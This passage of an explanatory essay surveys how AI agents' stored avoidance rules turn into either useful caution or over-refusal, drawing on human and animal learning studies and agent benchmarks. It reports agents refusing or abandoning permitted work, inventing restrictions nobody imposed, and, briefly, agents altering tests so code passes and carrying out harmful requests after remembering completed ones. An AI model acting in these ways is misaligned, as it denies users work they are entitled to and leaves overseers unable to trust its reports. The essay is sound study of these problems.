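*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) shows the effect more directly with a computer game called BeanFest. In the game, 88 students encountered beans that differed in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy, and eating a bad one took away 10. Each turn used one unit, and students earned five cents for every unit left at the end. They saw each of 36 beans three times and learned a bean's value only by eating it.

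During the game, the students learned to avoid bad beans, but the share of good beans they ate hardly changed. In a test afterwards, they classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones.

That gap could come from negativity bias, if people study bad results harder than good ones. To test this, the next experiment showed half the students what each bean would have done even when they turned it down. These students had just as much chance to dwell on bad results, but they classified good and bad beans equally well, so the missing feedback had caused the gap.

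Full feedback didn't remove every asymmetry. Students in both groups tended to judge new beans as bad, and a new bean had to look more like a known good bean to be judged good than like a known bad bean to be judged bad. If language models generalize in the same way, they could extend a rule about one unreliable tool to similar tools, and complete records of the first tool wouldn't prevent this.

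The fifth experiment most closely resembles an agent reading a stored lesson. Before playing, 75 students read a note from a supposedly successful earlier player about round beans with few speckles. Some students read that these beans were good, and others read that they were bad. A second note, from someone who had followed the advice, confirmed it. The advice was false for some students in each group.

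Students who wrongly believed the beans were good tried them, lost energy, and by the fourth encounter avoided them as often as students who had received a correct warning. Students who wrongly believed the beans were bad mostly kept avoiding them through all 15 encounters. Of the four groups, only this one did badly on these beans in the final test. Among students for whom the beans were good, the number of times they had tried one correlated very strongly with how accurately they classified them (r = 0.89).

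The effect depends on people believing the note. In an earlier version with milder wording and no second player, the advice made no overall difference. About half the students followed it the first two times it applied, and only they showed the same pattern.

People who follow bad advice may not notice that anything is wrong. In *Attitude learning through exploration* (2007), Eiser, Shook and Fazio told some students that most beans were bad, though half were good, and added, "if in doubt, don't eat". The more closely students followed this advice, the more effective they rated their own strategy, even though they misjudged more of the good beans. Those ratings fell with each bad bean a student had eaten but did not depend on good ones. An agent that marks its lessons as helpful or harmful, as ACE's Generator does, could make the same mistake. If it avoided a good tool and nothing went wrong,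 it could mark the avoidance rule as helpful.

The same pattern can arise without emotion, as Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003) showed in *Connectionist simulation of attitude learning*. They trained a small neural network on the same kind of problem and updated it only when it approached an input. The network classified all the bad inputs correctly but misclassified some of the good ones. This gap disappeared in a second version with a standing bias toward approaching.

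### Animals that keep avoiding a shock that never comes

Psychologists found a similar problem in animals. In a typical experiment, a light or tone comes on in one half of a divided cage, and a shock follows unless the animal crosses to the other half. In the 1950s, Solomon and Wynne trained dogs to jump a barrier in this way, and the dogs kept jumping long after the shocks had stopped.

Theorists found it hard to explain why an animal would jump to avoid a shock. Early researchers had treated avoidance as a reflex, like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. But salivating doesn't affect whether the food arrives, while the avoidance response cancels the shock, as the review *Avoidance learning* points out. Reward was also a difficult explanation. A reward normally strengthens the behavior that comes before it, but a successful jump is followed only by the absence of a shock, and it wasn't obvious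 how an absence could reward the jump.

Mowrer's answer was his two-factor theory, which *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* summarizes. First the animal learns to fear the signal because a shock follows it. Then jumping reduces the fear, and that relief rewards the jump.

The dogs kept jumping, although under the theory they should have gradually stopped. Each successful jump exposes the dog to the signal without a shock, so its fear should fade, and jumping should then bring less relief.

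In a rival account, the animal expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it crosses. Every crossing confirms the second expectation and leaves the first untested. As Eiser and colleagues put it, avoidance prevents a rat from ever finding that no shock follows the tone in that part of the cage. By contrast, a rat that is shocked somewhere it thought was safe soon learns to stay away.

Avoidance doesn't always last. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that first received unavoidable shocks about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then opened an escape route and turned off the shocks at the same time. The animals still learned to cross, and got faster over the first 20 trials. After 270 trials, they stayed put past the time when the shock used to arrive.

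A more direct method is to block the escape route and present the signal without the shock. The animal then finds that no shock follows, which it couldn't learn while it kept jumping, and its avoidance weakens. Both theories can explain this. On Mowrer's account, long exposure to the harmless signal reduces the fear, and on the rival account it disproves the expectation of shock. The method is humane only if the shock is off, because an animal that is shocked and can't escape learns that it was right to jump.

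### What carries over to written rules

Mowrer's mechanism depends on fear, so it has no obvious counterpart in a rule stored in a text file. But following a stored rule can also keep an agent from finding out whether the rule is still needed. For example, an agent that leaves every export to a person gets no evidence about whether it still has to.

The slow decay of avoidance seen in rodents may not occur in AI agents, because a rule stored as text doesn't fade by itself. The rule may be tested only if the model occasionally fails to follow it.

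Agents have a large advantage over the dogs, which could learn that the shock was off only by staying where they were. An agent can read a tool's status page, a list of recent fixes, or the logs of other agents that kept using the tool. This would resemble full feedback in BeanFest. Denrell (2007) likewise predicts that people take more risks when they can see what the rejected option would have yielded.

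Those logs may not exist, though. If many agents share one memory, one agent's failure with a tool can stop all the others from trying it. Denrell describes an equivalent effect in online reviews, where people avoid products with bad ratings, so few new buyers are left to correct the ratings.

### Dangers that a careful learner forgets

A correct rule has the reverse problem. If "check the account number before sending money" prevents every wrong transfer, a year of logs will contain no wrong transfers, and so no evidence that the rule is needed.

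Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that game-playing neural networks forget dangers because avoiding them leaves fewer examples to train on. In one toy game, a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. A standard network quickly learned to keep away from the edge. But it kept training on its own recent play, and as that play became safer, it included fewer falls. Eventually the network went back to walking uphill every time, and fell. Harsher penalties for falling don't solve this, because a penalty has no influence once the training data no longer includes falls.

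Their remedy was a separate "fear model", a second network that estimates the chance F(s) that a situation s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It keeps its own store of dangerous situations and never deletes them. Half of the examples in each of its training batches come from that store, however rare catastrophes have become. The main network then learns to aim for

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

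where r is the immediate reward, max Q is the value it expects from its best next action a′ in the new situation s′, and λ sets how much the fear counts.

With this addition, every network in the hill game stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying the catastrophes more often had not helped. The warning also had to come early enough. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, a fear model trained on only the last five moves before each fall often gave its warning too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues used the last 20. In the submarine game Seaquest, however, the networks scored higher but had catastrophes about as often as before.

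These networks store what they learn in their weights, where new training can overwrite it. A written rule can be lost more suddenly, because a system that prunes its memory can delete it in one step.

### Judging safety lessons by output

*Teaching an AI Agent What Harm Means* (Bob, 2026) is a post written in the voice of a coding agent with about 200 stored lessons. The agent's memory system compared sessions that used a lesson with sessions that didn't. If a lesson seemed to make no difference to a session's grade, the system archived it, and the agent stopped seeing it.

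The grade measured how much work the agent finished and whether it had chosen the right work. A lesson against skipping the automatic checks that run before code is saved improves neither. It slows the agent slightly, and the accidents it prevents don't appear in the record. According to Bob, the system was therefore gradually archiving the lessons that prevented damage.

Bob added a third grade, for avoiding harm. The overall grade became 40% productivity, 35% choice of work and 25% avoidance of harm, and each lesson now states which of the three it is meant to improve. To learn what kinds of harm had occurred, Bob searched 90 days of records and found 30 incidents, including ten changes that someone had to undo and five that broke the project's automated tests. Most of the incidents were discovered within a day.

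Detecting harm automatically proved difficult. One detector flagged 338 occasions when a change had apparently broken the tests, but only four matched known incidents. Most of the others came from unreliable tests or temporary infrastructure faults. Bob left that detector out of the grades and relied on a simpler one that looks for changes that were later undone.

The explanation is plausible, but the post offers little evidence of how often this happened and no count of the safety lessons that the old system archived. The four lessons it describes as saved are all meant to improve productivity, and the new grading slightly demoted them from "promote" to "keep".

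Even a perfect harm score would need a lot of data. Suppose that without a certain rule, one session in 1,000 would end in a serious accident. If the system hid the rule for 100 sessions to test it, there would be a 90% chance of no accident, which would make the rule look useless. It would take about 3,000 sessions without the rule to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident.

### Prohibitions that fade during a long session

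A rule can stay in an agent's memory and input but still lose its influence as a session goes on. Gamage (2026) argues in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that this happens to prohibitions in particular. Twelve models worked through a simulated software fault in conversations of up to 25 turns. In the second turn, each model read a policy with eight formatting rules. Five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points, and three were requirements, such as including a particular incident number in every response. At a chosen turn, the model had to write a detailed report on the incident.

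In Gamage's main example, Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, while it included the incident number every time. Results for individual rules are available for only four of the twelve models. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any point. The table gives the other three models' compliance at turn 5 and turn 25.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
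|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% |
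| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% |

The results don't support a general law that prohibitions fade and requirements last. The ban on bullet points faded in all three models and the ban on code blocks clearly faded in one, but most other prohibitions held at 90% or more. Qwen ignored the audit tag requirement more often than not throughout. The bullet point ban is also a special case, because models have a strong tendency to use bullet points in detailed reports.

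Gamage's preferred explanation is that the growing conversation draws the model's attention away from the policy. Adding descriptions of 20 unrelated tools, about 10,000 tokens, cut compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 from 73% to 50% for Mistral and from 60% to 10% for Qwen. Another possible explanation is that the model copies its own earlier responses, which remain in the conversation. Each response that begins with "STATUS:" is an example of following that rule, but a response without bullet points contains no visible reminder of the rule against them. Once the model uses bullet points, it has an example of the forbidden behavior to copy. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these explanations.

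An agent's prohibition on deleting a shared folder may hold up better than the formatting rules because the agent would only occasionally be tempted to break it. It may also hold up worse, because the occasion may come hours after the agent last had reason to consider the rule. Results for formatting rules can't show which is more likely. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral, though none of the experiment's three conditions included such reminders. Repetition can also hurt performance, since Sentry's agents did worse when failure lessons were always in view.

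### Expiry dates

The simplest way to correct wrong rules is to let them expire. Suppose the agent that drops its 90%-reliable tool after one failure avoids it only for a fixed number of runs. It then uses the tool for ten runs on average until the next failure, and avoids it again. The table shows how often the agent would use the good tool, and how often the same policy would lead it to retry a tool that really had broken.

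| Rule expires after | Share of runs with the good tool | Failures per 100 runs with a broken tool |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs | 77% | 25 |
| 10 runs | 50% | 9 |
| 30 runs | 25% | 3 |
| 100 runs | 9% | 1 |
| Never | 0% in the long run | 0 in the long run |

Denrell and March identified this trade-off, which arises because forgetting protects bad options as well as good ones. No expiry date does well in both columns. The agent would do better to wait for two failures in a row before writing the rule. It would then keep the good tool for 110 runs on average instead of ten, but would have one extra failure with a broken tool.

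Expiry suits rules about temporary problems, such as an outage or a bug in one version of a program, but is poorly suited to rules about permanent dangers. If an agent has a daily chance to wipe a database, and the only safeguard is a rule that expires 30 days after each wipe, it could wipe the database about 12 times a year.

### Retests

An agent can retest an avoidance rule while still following it for real work, by occasionally trying the tool where a failure would do little harm. In the nightly export, it could use Zanric for the real job and have Ellery export the same records to a spare folder. After 20 nights it would have a fair idea of how often Ellery works. To retest a rule about deletion, it could run the command on a disposable copy of the files or use a preview mode that lists what the command would remove.

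BeanFest suggests that smaller penalties for failure lead to more learning. In one experiment by Fazio and colleagues, students gained 10 points for trying a good bean and lost 2 for trying a bad one, and they tried 73% of the beans they saw. When good beans gained them 2 points and bad ones lost them 10, they tried 63%, and the gap between what they learned about bad and good beans was larger. The simulated network with a standing bias toward approaching also supports this conclusion.

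The number of retests an agent needs depends on the smoke detector threshold. For everyday mistakes, where the threshold is near 50%, five successes in a row are enough to drop the rule, because an action that fails half the time would succeed five times in a row only 3% of the time. Where the threshold is near 1%, the agent would need about 300 successes in a row for similar confidence. An action with a 1% risk would cause harm three times, on average, in 300 trials. Retesting is therefore practical for everyday rules, but for dangerous actions it is acceptable only when the test can't cause that harm.

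A safe test can also mislead, because a deletion command that works on a copy may still fail on the real folder, where other programs are using the files.

### Protecting rules about permanent harm

It is better to exempt rules about the most serious dangers from the processes that remove other rules. Lipton and colleagues set a precedent by storing dangerous situations permanently. In an agent's memory, a protected rule would have no expiry date, and the system couldn't delete it for lack of upvotes, merge it into a vaguer rule, or archive it for failing to raise output.

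Lipton and colleagues also calculated how much reward such protection can lose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the best possible policy enters the supposed danger zone on at most a share ε of its steps. Adding the fear penalty then lowers a learner's achievable average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5, the value they used for Atari games, and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step.

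The guarantee is useful only if good work rarely requires the feared action. That would be true of a rule like "never wipe the production database", because an agent almost never needs to wipe one. But ordinary tidying often involves deleting folders, so for "never delete a folder", ε would be large and the bound very weak.

Protection also makes a wrong rule permanent. A protected rule that mistakenly forbids something useful is like the false warning in BeanFest, but the system also can't forget it. The list of protected rules should therefore be short, and each rule should name a specific action and record the incident or reason behind it. A person can then check whether the danger still exists, without waiting for the agent to test the rule.

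## When an avoidance rule becomes useful caution and when it becomes refusal

Whether an avoidance rule leads to useful caution or to over-refusal depends largely on how far it extends beyond the failure the agent learned it from. Suppose an agent deletes a folder that another program was using. It could store "check that nothing is using a folder before deleting it" or "never delete a folder". Either rule would have prevented the accident, but the second also stops the agent from clearing out temporary folders.

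### How far a lesson should spread

*Unifying principles of generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2024) defines generalization as applying limited experience to new situations. In animals, it usually weakens gradually. In 1956, Guttman and Kalish rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit in one color, then lit the key in other colors. The further a color was from the original, the less the pigeons pecked. Psychologists call this decline a generalization gradient.

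A gradient makes it possible to work out how far an avoidance rule ought to reach. Suppose that after an accident an agent puts the chance of harm at 90% if it repeats the same action in the same situation. In a situation that differs by a distance d, let the chance be 0.9 × e^(−d). (The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that generalization falls off exponentially in this way.) By the smoke detector arithmetic, where C is the cost of a false alarm and H the cost of the harm, the agent should hold back as long as

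0.9 × e^(−d) > C/(C + H)

which means that d must be less than ln(0.9 × (C + H)/C).

If C and H are equal, the limit is ln(1.8), or about 0.6. If the harm is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is ln(90.9), or about 4.5. The same evidence from the same accident therefore justifies a rule that reaches more than seven times as far in the second case. A broad rule may be reasonable caution for wiping databases but over-refusal for running searches.

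A written rule applies equally to every case its wording covers. "Never delete a folder" covers both a scratch folder the agent made a minute ago and the company's shared drive. Either the rule has to state its limits, or the model has to work them out each time it reads the rule.

Learners can avoid too much or too little. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes how wild animals in human-altered environments avoid things that would benefit them and approach things that harm them, and it argues that learning often can't be relied on to fix either mistake. In BeanFest, people leaned toward avoidance when judging new beans.

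### What the learner blames

How broadly a lesson applies also depends on which part of the experience the learner blames. Garcia (1981) describes an experiment that he and Koelling published in 1966. Rats drank sweet water that was also "bright and noisy", because drinking it set off lights and sounds. Some rats then received shocks, while others became ill. The shocked rats later avoided bright, noisy water but still drank sweet water. The rats that had been ill did the reverse.

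Several journals rejected the paper, so Garcia and his colleagues tried again with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a certain size, and illness made them avoid a certain taste. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a history of the research, notes that the 1966 experiment lacked important controls, which later studies addressed.

The rats evidently did not treat every feature of the water as an equally likely cause. This usually helps, since spoiled food is more likely to taste odd than to make a noise. A language model reading the record of a failed run also has expectations about causes, and these can mislead it, as they did when models invented rule violations in a simple board game.

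A learner can also stop learning too early, after finding one feature that seems to explain the harm. Rich and Gureckis (2015) tested this in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*. They asked 101 people to play a beekeeper collecting honey from hives. The bees varied in four features, such as stripes or spots, which made 16 varieties. Whether a bee was dangerous depended only on a particular combination of two of these features. Harvesting a friendly hive earned the player 2 cents, and harvesting a dangerous one cost 10 cents. Half the players learned whether a hive was dangerous only if they harvested it, while the others found out even when they stayed away.

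Suppose striped bees with double wings are dangerous, and a player concludes that all striped bees are dangerous. The player then avoids eight varieties, four of them friendly, and gives up a third of the friendly hives. Since the player never approaches a striped bee again, the player never learns that wings matter too.

The avoidance even looks sensible by the player's own lights. Half of the striped bees are dangerous, so a player who sees only the stripes expects to lose 4 cents on average by approaching one:

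0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −4

An agent could apply the smoke detector threshold correctly and still make the same mistake. If it groups safe and dangerous cases together, the group's average risk can justify avoiding all of them.

In a later test, players who had learned only from hives they tried chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those who had seen every result. The first group's choices also fitted a one-feature rule more closely, so their extra errors weren't simply random. The two groups didn't differ significantly in points, partly because a few players with full information kept approaching nearly everything.

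This trap can occur without bad luck. Each variety of bee was always dangerous or always friendly, so checking whether each sting really happened would not have exposed the mistake. An agent could make the same mistake if exports failed only when it used Ellery for files over a certain size. If it blamed Ellery alone, it would also stop using Ellery for small files and never see those exports succeed.

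Rich and Gureckis looked for remedies in computer simulations. When they gave every variety its own distinctive mark, the simulated learner eventually did almost as well as one with full feedback, but the mark helped only slightly when the learner had as few rounds as the human players. In *The limits of learning* (2018), however, the same researchers report that people kept falling into the trap despite several changes that should have prevented it.

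Children may be better than adults at avoiding it. In Liquin and Gopnik (2022), *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, 10% of 42 adults found the correct two-feature rule, and 69% settled on a one-feature rule. Among 64 children aged four to seven, 70% found the correct rule. That figure overstates the children's success, because the researchers had excluded 31 others whose answers contradicted what they had seen. But children also explored more and learned better in a later experiment that treated both age groups alike. Adults who saw the kind of evidence children had gathered learned as children did.

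Exploring lost the children stickers, and they finished with an average of 9.4, about the same as the 9.6 stars that adults earned with a worse understanding. Gathering this kind of evidence makes sense for an agent working on disposable copies or low-stakes tasks, but it makes much less sense with real payments.

### Learned helplessness

In the most extreme case, a learner generalizes from a bad experience so broadly that it stops trying altogether. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) recounts how researchers came across this in the 1960s. Dogs that had received 64 shocks they could not control later failed to escape a shock in a different apparatus, although they only had to jump over a low barrier.

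Seligman and Maier set out to explain this in 1967, using three groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group was paired with one of these dogs and received the same shocks, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks. Later, the dogs that had lacked control failed to learn to escape shocks, while those that had been able to end them learned as well as the dogs that had received none. Dogs that first experienced shocks they could control were also protected against the effect of later uncontrollable shocks.

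The original explanation was that the helpless dogs had learned something true about the first apparatus and applied it too widely. They had compared two probabilities and found them equal:

P(shock ends | the dog acts) = P(shock ends | the dog does not act)

They then expected their actions to be useless in the new apparatus too. A learner that tracked only the first probability couldn't tell whether its action had caused the result or merely come before it.

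Maier and Seligman reversed this explanation in 2016. They now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, caused by strong activation of serotonin cells in the brainstem, and that the animal instead learns that it has control. When its actions work, circuits in the front of the brain detect this and dampen the brainstem's response, and the change protects the animal later. The old theory also had trouble explaining why the dogs' passivity wore off after two or three days, which would be strange if they had learned a general fact about the world.

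The brainstem biology doesn't apply to agents, but the two probabilities do. If the storage service is down and exports fail nine times in ten with either tool, the choice of tool makes no difference, and a rule against Ellery is wrong even though Ellery keeps failing. A single failed run shows only what happened after the action the agent took. Estimating the probability of failure without that action requires runs in which the agent did something else, which is an argument for designs like ExpeL that compare failed and successful attempts at the same task.

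The revised theory also suggests that if an agent's memory is full of warnings, adding one method that works may help more than deleting some of the warnings. The system in *Memory as Belief* could build such a memory from repeated failures. The suggestion rests on an analogy, and nobody seems to have tested it on agents.

The existing attempt to apply the idea to language models is weak evidence. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a model that analyzed other companies but declined to analyze its own provider. The data come from a single 86-turn conversation, and Lee explains the behavior through training, not memory.

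### How researchers measure over-refusal

Early tests of over-refusal used single questions. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) includes 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that share words with dangerous ones. It also includes unsafe questions, so a model can't score well by answering everything. OR-Bench, from the same year, used language models to produce about 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't.

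An agent can over-refuse without explicitly declining a task, by skipping a step or stopping before the work is finished. *AgentGuard (Dai and Wang, 2026)* defines over-refusal as refusing, skipping or abandoning legitimate work that is still authorized, possible and safe. This includes work the agent could have continued after rightly blocking a harmful step.

### Stored refusals

Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing whether remembered caution turns into over-refusal. In their main experiments, agents remembered only harmless tasks, which gave them execution bias. In a further experiment with ReasoningBank, they mixed in memories from 50 harmful web tasks or 50 harmful household tasks. They set by hand whether the agent remembered refusing these tasks, completing them, or some of each. They then tested the agent on other harmful requests and on harmless tasks.

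With GPT-4o, memories of completed harmful tasks made the agent carry out more and more harmful requests as it worked. Stored refusals considerably reduced this rise, even when the memory also contained completed harmful tasks. But the agent's success on harmless tasks fell noticeably.

The household tests showed the same general pattern with three other models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B. With each model, agents that remembered only refusals had the lowest rate of harmful actions but also completed fewer harmless tasks. The rate of harmful actions was especially steady with Qwen3-14B. Agents that remembered a mixture of refusals and completed harmful tasks fell in between on both measures. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B, agents that remembered only completed harmful tasks were more dangerous than those that remembered only harmless tasks.

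Zhao and colleagues interpret the drop in task success on harmless tasks as a sign of over-refusal. That is plausible, but an agent can also fail a task without refusing it. The agent saw three memories at a time, so a stored refusal could have replaced a useful lesson about finding an object or filling in a form, and the agent would then do worse without being more cautious. Counting the refusals among the failed harmless tasks would settle which explanation is right.

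The proportion of harmful tasks was also high. If the harmless tasks were the same ones as in the earlier ReasoningBank experiments, about a third of the web tasks and a sixth of the household tasks behind these memories were harmful. An ordinary user's agent would store far fewer refusals and would probably retrieve them less often when handling harmless requests. The experiment shows that stored refusals can reduce the useful work an agent does, but developers can't use its graphs to predict how much useful work other agents would lose for a given gain in safety.

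### Restrictions that nobody imposed

Agents also hold back because of rules they have made up. *OptionWorld (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026)* tested six AI systems as personal assistants in eight simulated lives, each lasting 60 days. An assistant had to notice problems, such as an insurer listing a paid premium as unpaid, and deal with them before a deadline. Each system attempted all 192 problems three times.

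The researchers assigned each of 1,936 failures a main cause or recorded that the evidence was insufficient. In 18.9% of these failures, the assistant had imposed a restriction that wasn't in the task. The last column below shows these cases as a share of each system's 576 attempts.

| System | Share of classified failures | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 29.8% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.4% | 15% |
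| Grok 4.6 | 22.3% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.3% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1% |

GPT-6 Astra ran in a different software setup from the other five, so its low rate may not be due to the model alone.

In one case, Qwen requested a rent review on day 19, but the system rejected the request because the evidence didn't match the procedure. Qwen guessed that a record was missing and saved a note to retry "after a companion entry", though the rejection hadn't mentioned one. On day 24, with two days left, it reported that it hadn't retried because no such entry had arrived. By saving its guess about the cause to memory, Qwen had made it a condition for acting on later days.

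That case involved memory, but the 18.9% as a whole isn't evidence that memory makes agents hold back, because the study didn't test a version without saved notes. An assistant can also invent a restriction on the spot, for example by treating a ban on making commitments as a ban on asking questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a false note directly. They gave another model, Qwen3-Max, a note prohibiting contact with someone the model was allowed to question. They repeated one moment from each of six simulated lives ten times.

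| Note | Permitted questions asked |
|---|---|
| False ban | 5 of 60 |
| False ban in other words | 8 of 60 |
| Corrected to separate asking from committing | 60 of 60 |

After the correction, the model never attempted contact in 360 further trials where it really was forbidden. The model could therefore respect a ban and still ask questions elsewhere, provided that its note correctly specified when the ban applied.

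The false ban didn't always stop the model from asking questions, either. When the researchers rearranged the records and stated that a temporary wait was over, the model asked its questions again even with the false note in view. The researchers had written the notes themselves, and they measured only whether the model asked a question, not whether it finished the task.

### Rules with limits

Correcting a rule after it has done damage takes a lot of work, so it would be better to write its limits in from the start. AgentGuard does this for coding agents. Each of its rules has five parts: when the rule applies, what not to do, when the ban is lifted, what to do instead, and at which stage of the work to apply it.

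A rule from the export job badly needs this treatment: "after an error like this, leave the next export to a person". "Like this" could mean any error. The rule also lets tonight's problem change tomorrow's run and gives the agent nothing useful to do. The table shows an example from Dai and Wang beside a rewritten export rule.

| Part | Dai and Wang's example | The export rule, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
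| When | The task is to fix source code, and a test exposes the bug | The export tool returns "temporarily unavailable" |
| Do not | Change the test so that the code passes | End the run with the export missing and nobody informed |
| Unless | The task asks for a correction to the test | A person has canceled tonight's export |
| Instead | Fix the code and run the test again | Try the other tool once, check the folder, and call a person if that also fails |
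| Apply at | Changing and checking the project | After the error, in the same run only |

The original rule might stop the agent from ever exporting anything again. Under the new one, the agent starts each night with its better tool and calls a person only if both tools fail, which happens on about 6% of nights (0.16 × 0.40) if their failures are independent. The last line matters because Nakayashiki found that models applied recovery advice to the first choice of the next run.

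AgentGuard derived 15 rules from 461 records of coding agents going wrong. It merged a specific rule into a general one only if the general rule didn't forbid any additional legitimate work. Like Sentry, it keeps only some of its guidance in the agent's context. The agent identifies the kind of work it is about to do, then loads the rules for that kind.

Dai and Wang ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 new tasks, three times with the rules and three times without. Every task combined legitimate work with a trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

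| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Trap handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible harmless work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Over-refusal | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |

This is the best evidence that rules learned from failures can produce useful caution, but it also shows that they produce over-refusal. The rise in over-refusal is unlikely to be due to chance, though the drop in completed harmless work could be (p = 0.199). The agent without rules also left plenty of harmless work unfinished, but never because it refused.

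Three reviewers also judged what the rules had changed in each of the 300 runs. In 129 runs the rules prevented an abnormal action, and in 100 of these they did so without blocking any harmless work, so the benefit didn't come simply from doing less. In 55 runs the rules led the agent to leave harmless work undone, usually because it stopped after a rule applied instead of continuing with the rest of the task. In seven runs they led to a new abnormal action. The reviewers could tell which runs had used the rules, and this may have influenced their judgments.

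The balance would look different in ordinary use, where most tasks contain no trap. Suppose one task in 100 has a trap, the rules prevent harm only in those tasks, and they make the agent lose harmless work at the same rate with or without a trap. For every abnormal action the rules prevented, the agent would lose harmless work in about 43 tasks. This figure is probably too high, since many of the losses seem to have resulted from the trap itself. A test on tasks without traps would give a better estimate.

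The five-part format may not have caused the improvement. Dai and Wang compared using all 15 rules with using none, but didn't test the rules without their exceptions and alternatives. They also cite *Guardrails Beat Guidance* as showing that prohibitions consistently work better than positive advice, but its data don't support a claim that strong.

If an avoidance rule allows exceptions, the agent has to judge whether one applies, and it can judge wrongly. For rare and disastrous actions, such as wiping a production database, a flat ban enforced by software is probably better. Exceptions are more useful when the forbidden action is also a normal part of the job.

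### Rules and reasons

No list of exceptions can cover every case, but including the reason for a rule might help the agent with cases the list misses. If a memory contains "never delete a folder, because one we deleted in March was in use by the backup program", the agent can work out that the reason doesn't apply to an empty folder it has just created. It couldn't work this out from "never delete a folder" alone.

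Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, makes a related argument about narrow rules. Anthropic worries that if Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, Claude might generalize to being the kind of entity that puts covering itself ahead of the needs of the person it is talking to. The rule would then have unintentionally changed Claude's behavior far beyond emotional conversations.

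That passage is about training, not memory. A stored rule might also affect the agent's behavior on unrelated tasks while the rule is in its context, but the passage isn't evidence of this.

The evidence on whether it helps to store reasons in memory is indirect and mixed. In Shao and colleagues' medical test, the stored ratings came with explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 used the explanations to discount the misleading ratings, but Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the ratings anyway.

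Reasons can also make a rule worse. Qwen's reason, a missing rent record, was wrong, and it gave the assistant grounds to keep waiting. A reason is most useful when it records something the agent or a person can check, such as the folder, the program and what happened. No experiment appears to have given agents the same stored rule with and without its reason, although one would be fairly easy to run.

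### Conditions that favor caution or refusal

Some of the conditions in this table come from experiments on agents, and others only from people, animals or arithmetic.

| Useful caution is more likely when | Over-refusal is more likely when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is far more costly than a false alarm | The harm is about as costly as a false alarm | Arithmetic based on Nesse's smoke detector |
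| The rule names the full combination of features that caused the harm | The rule blames one feature and covers safe cases too | Rich and Gureckis; Liquin and Gopnik (people) |
| The agent can see what would have happened if it had acted | The agent learns only from what it tries | BeanFest; Rich and Gureckis (people) |
| The memory also contains an action that works | The memory contains only warnings | Baratta and colleagues (animals, by analogy) |
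| The restriction comes from a user or the task | The agent guessed it and saved the guess | Zhang and colleagues (one traced case, and a test with notes the researchers wrote) |
| The agent carries on with the safe part of the task | The agent stops once a rule applies | Dai and Wang (reviewed runs of one coding agent) |
| Stored refusals appear beside similar harmful requests | Stored refusals appear beside harmless requests | Zhao and colleagues found both effects, but didn't test retrieval separately |
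| The agent sees recovery advice when it is needed | The advice is always in view | Ji and colleagues' tests of Sentry (a small model, measuring task success) |
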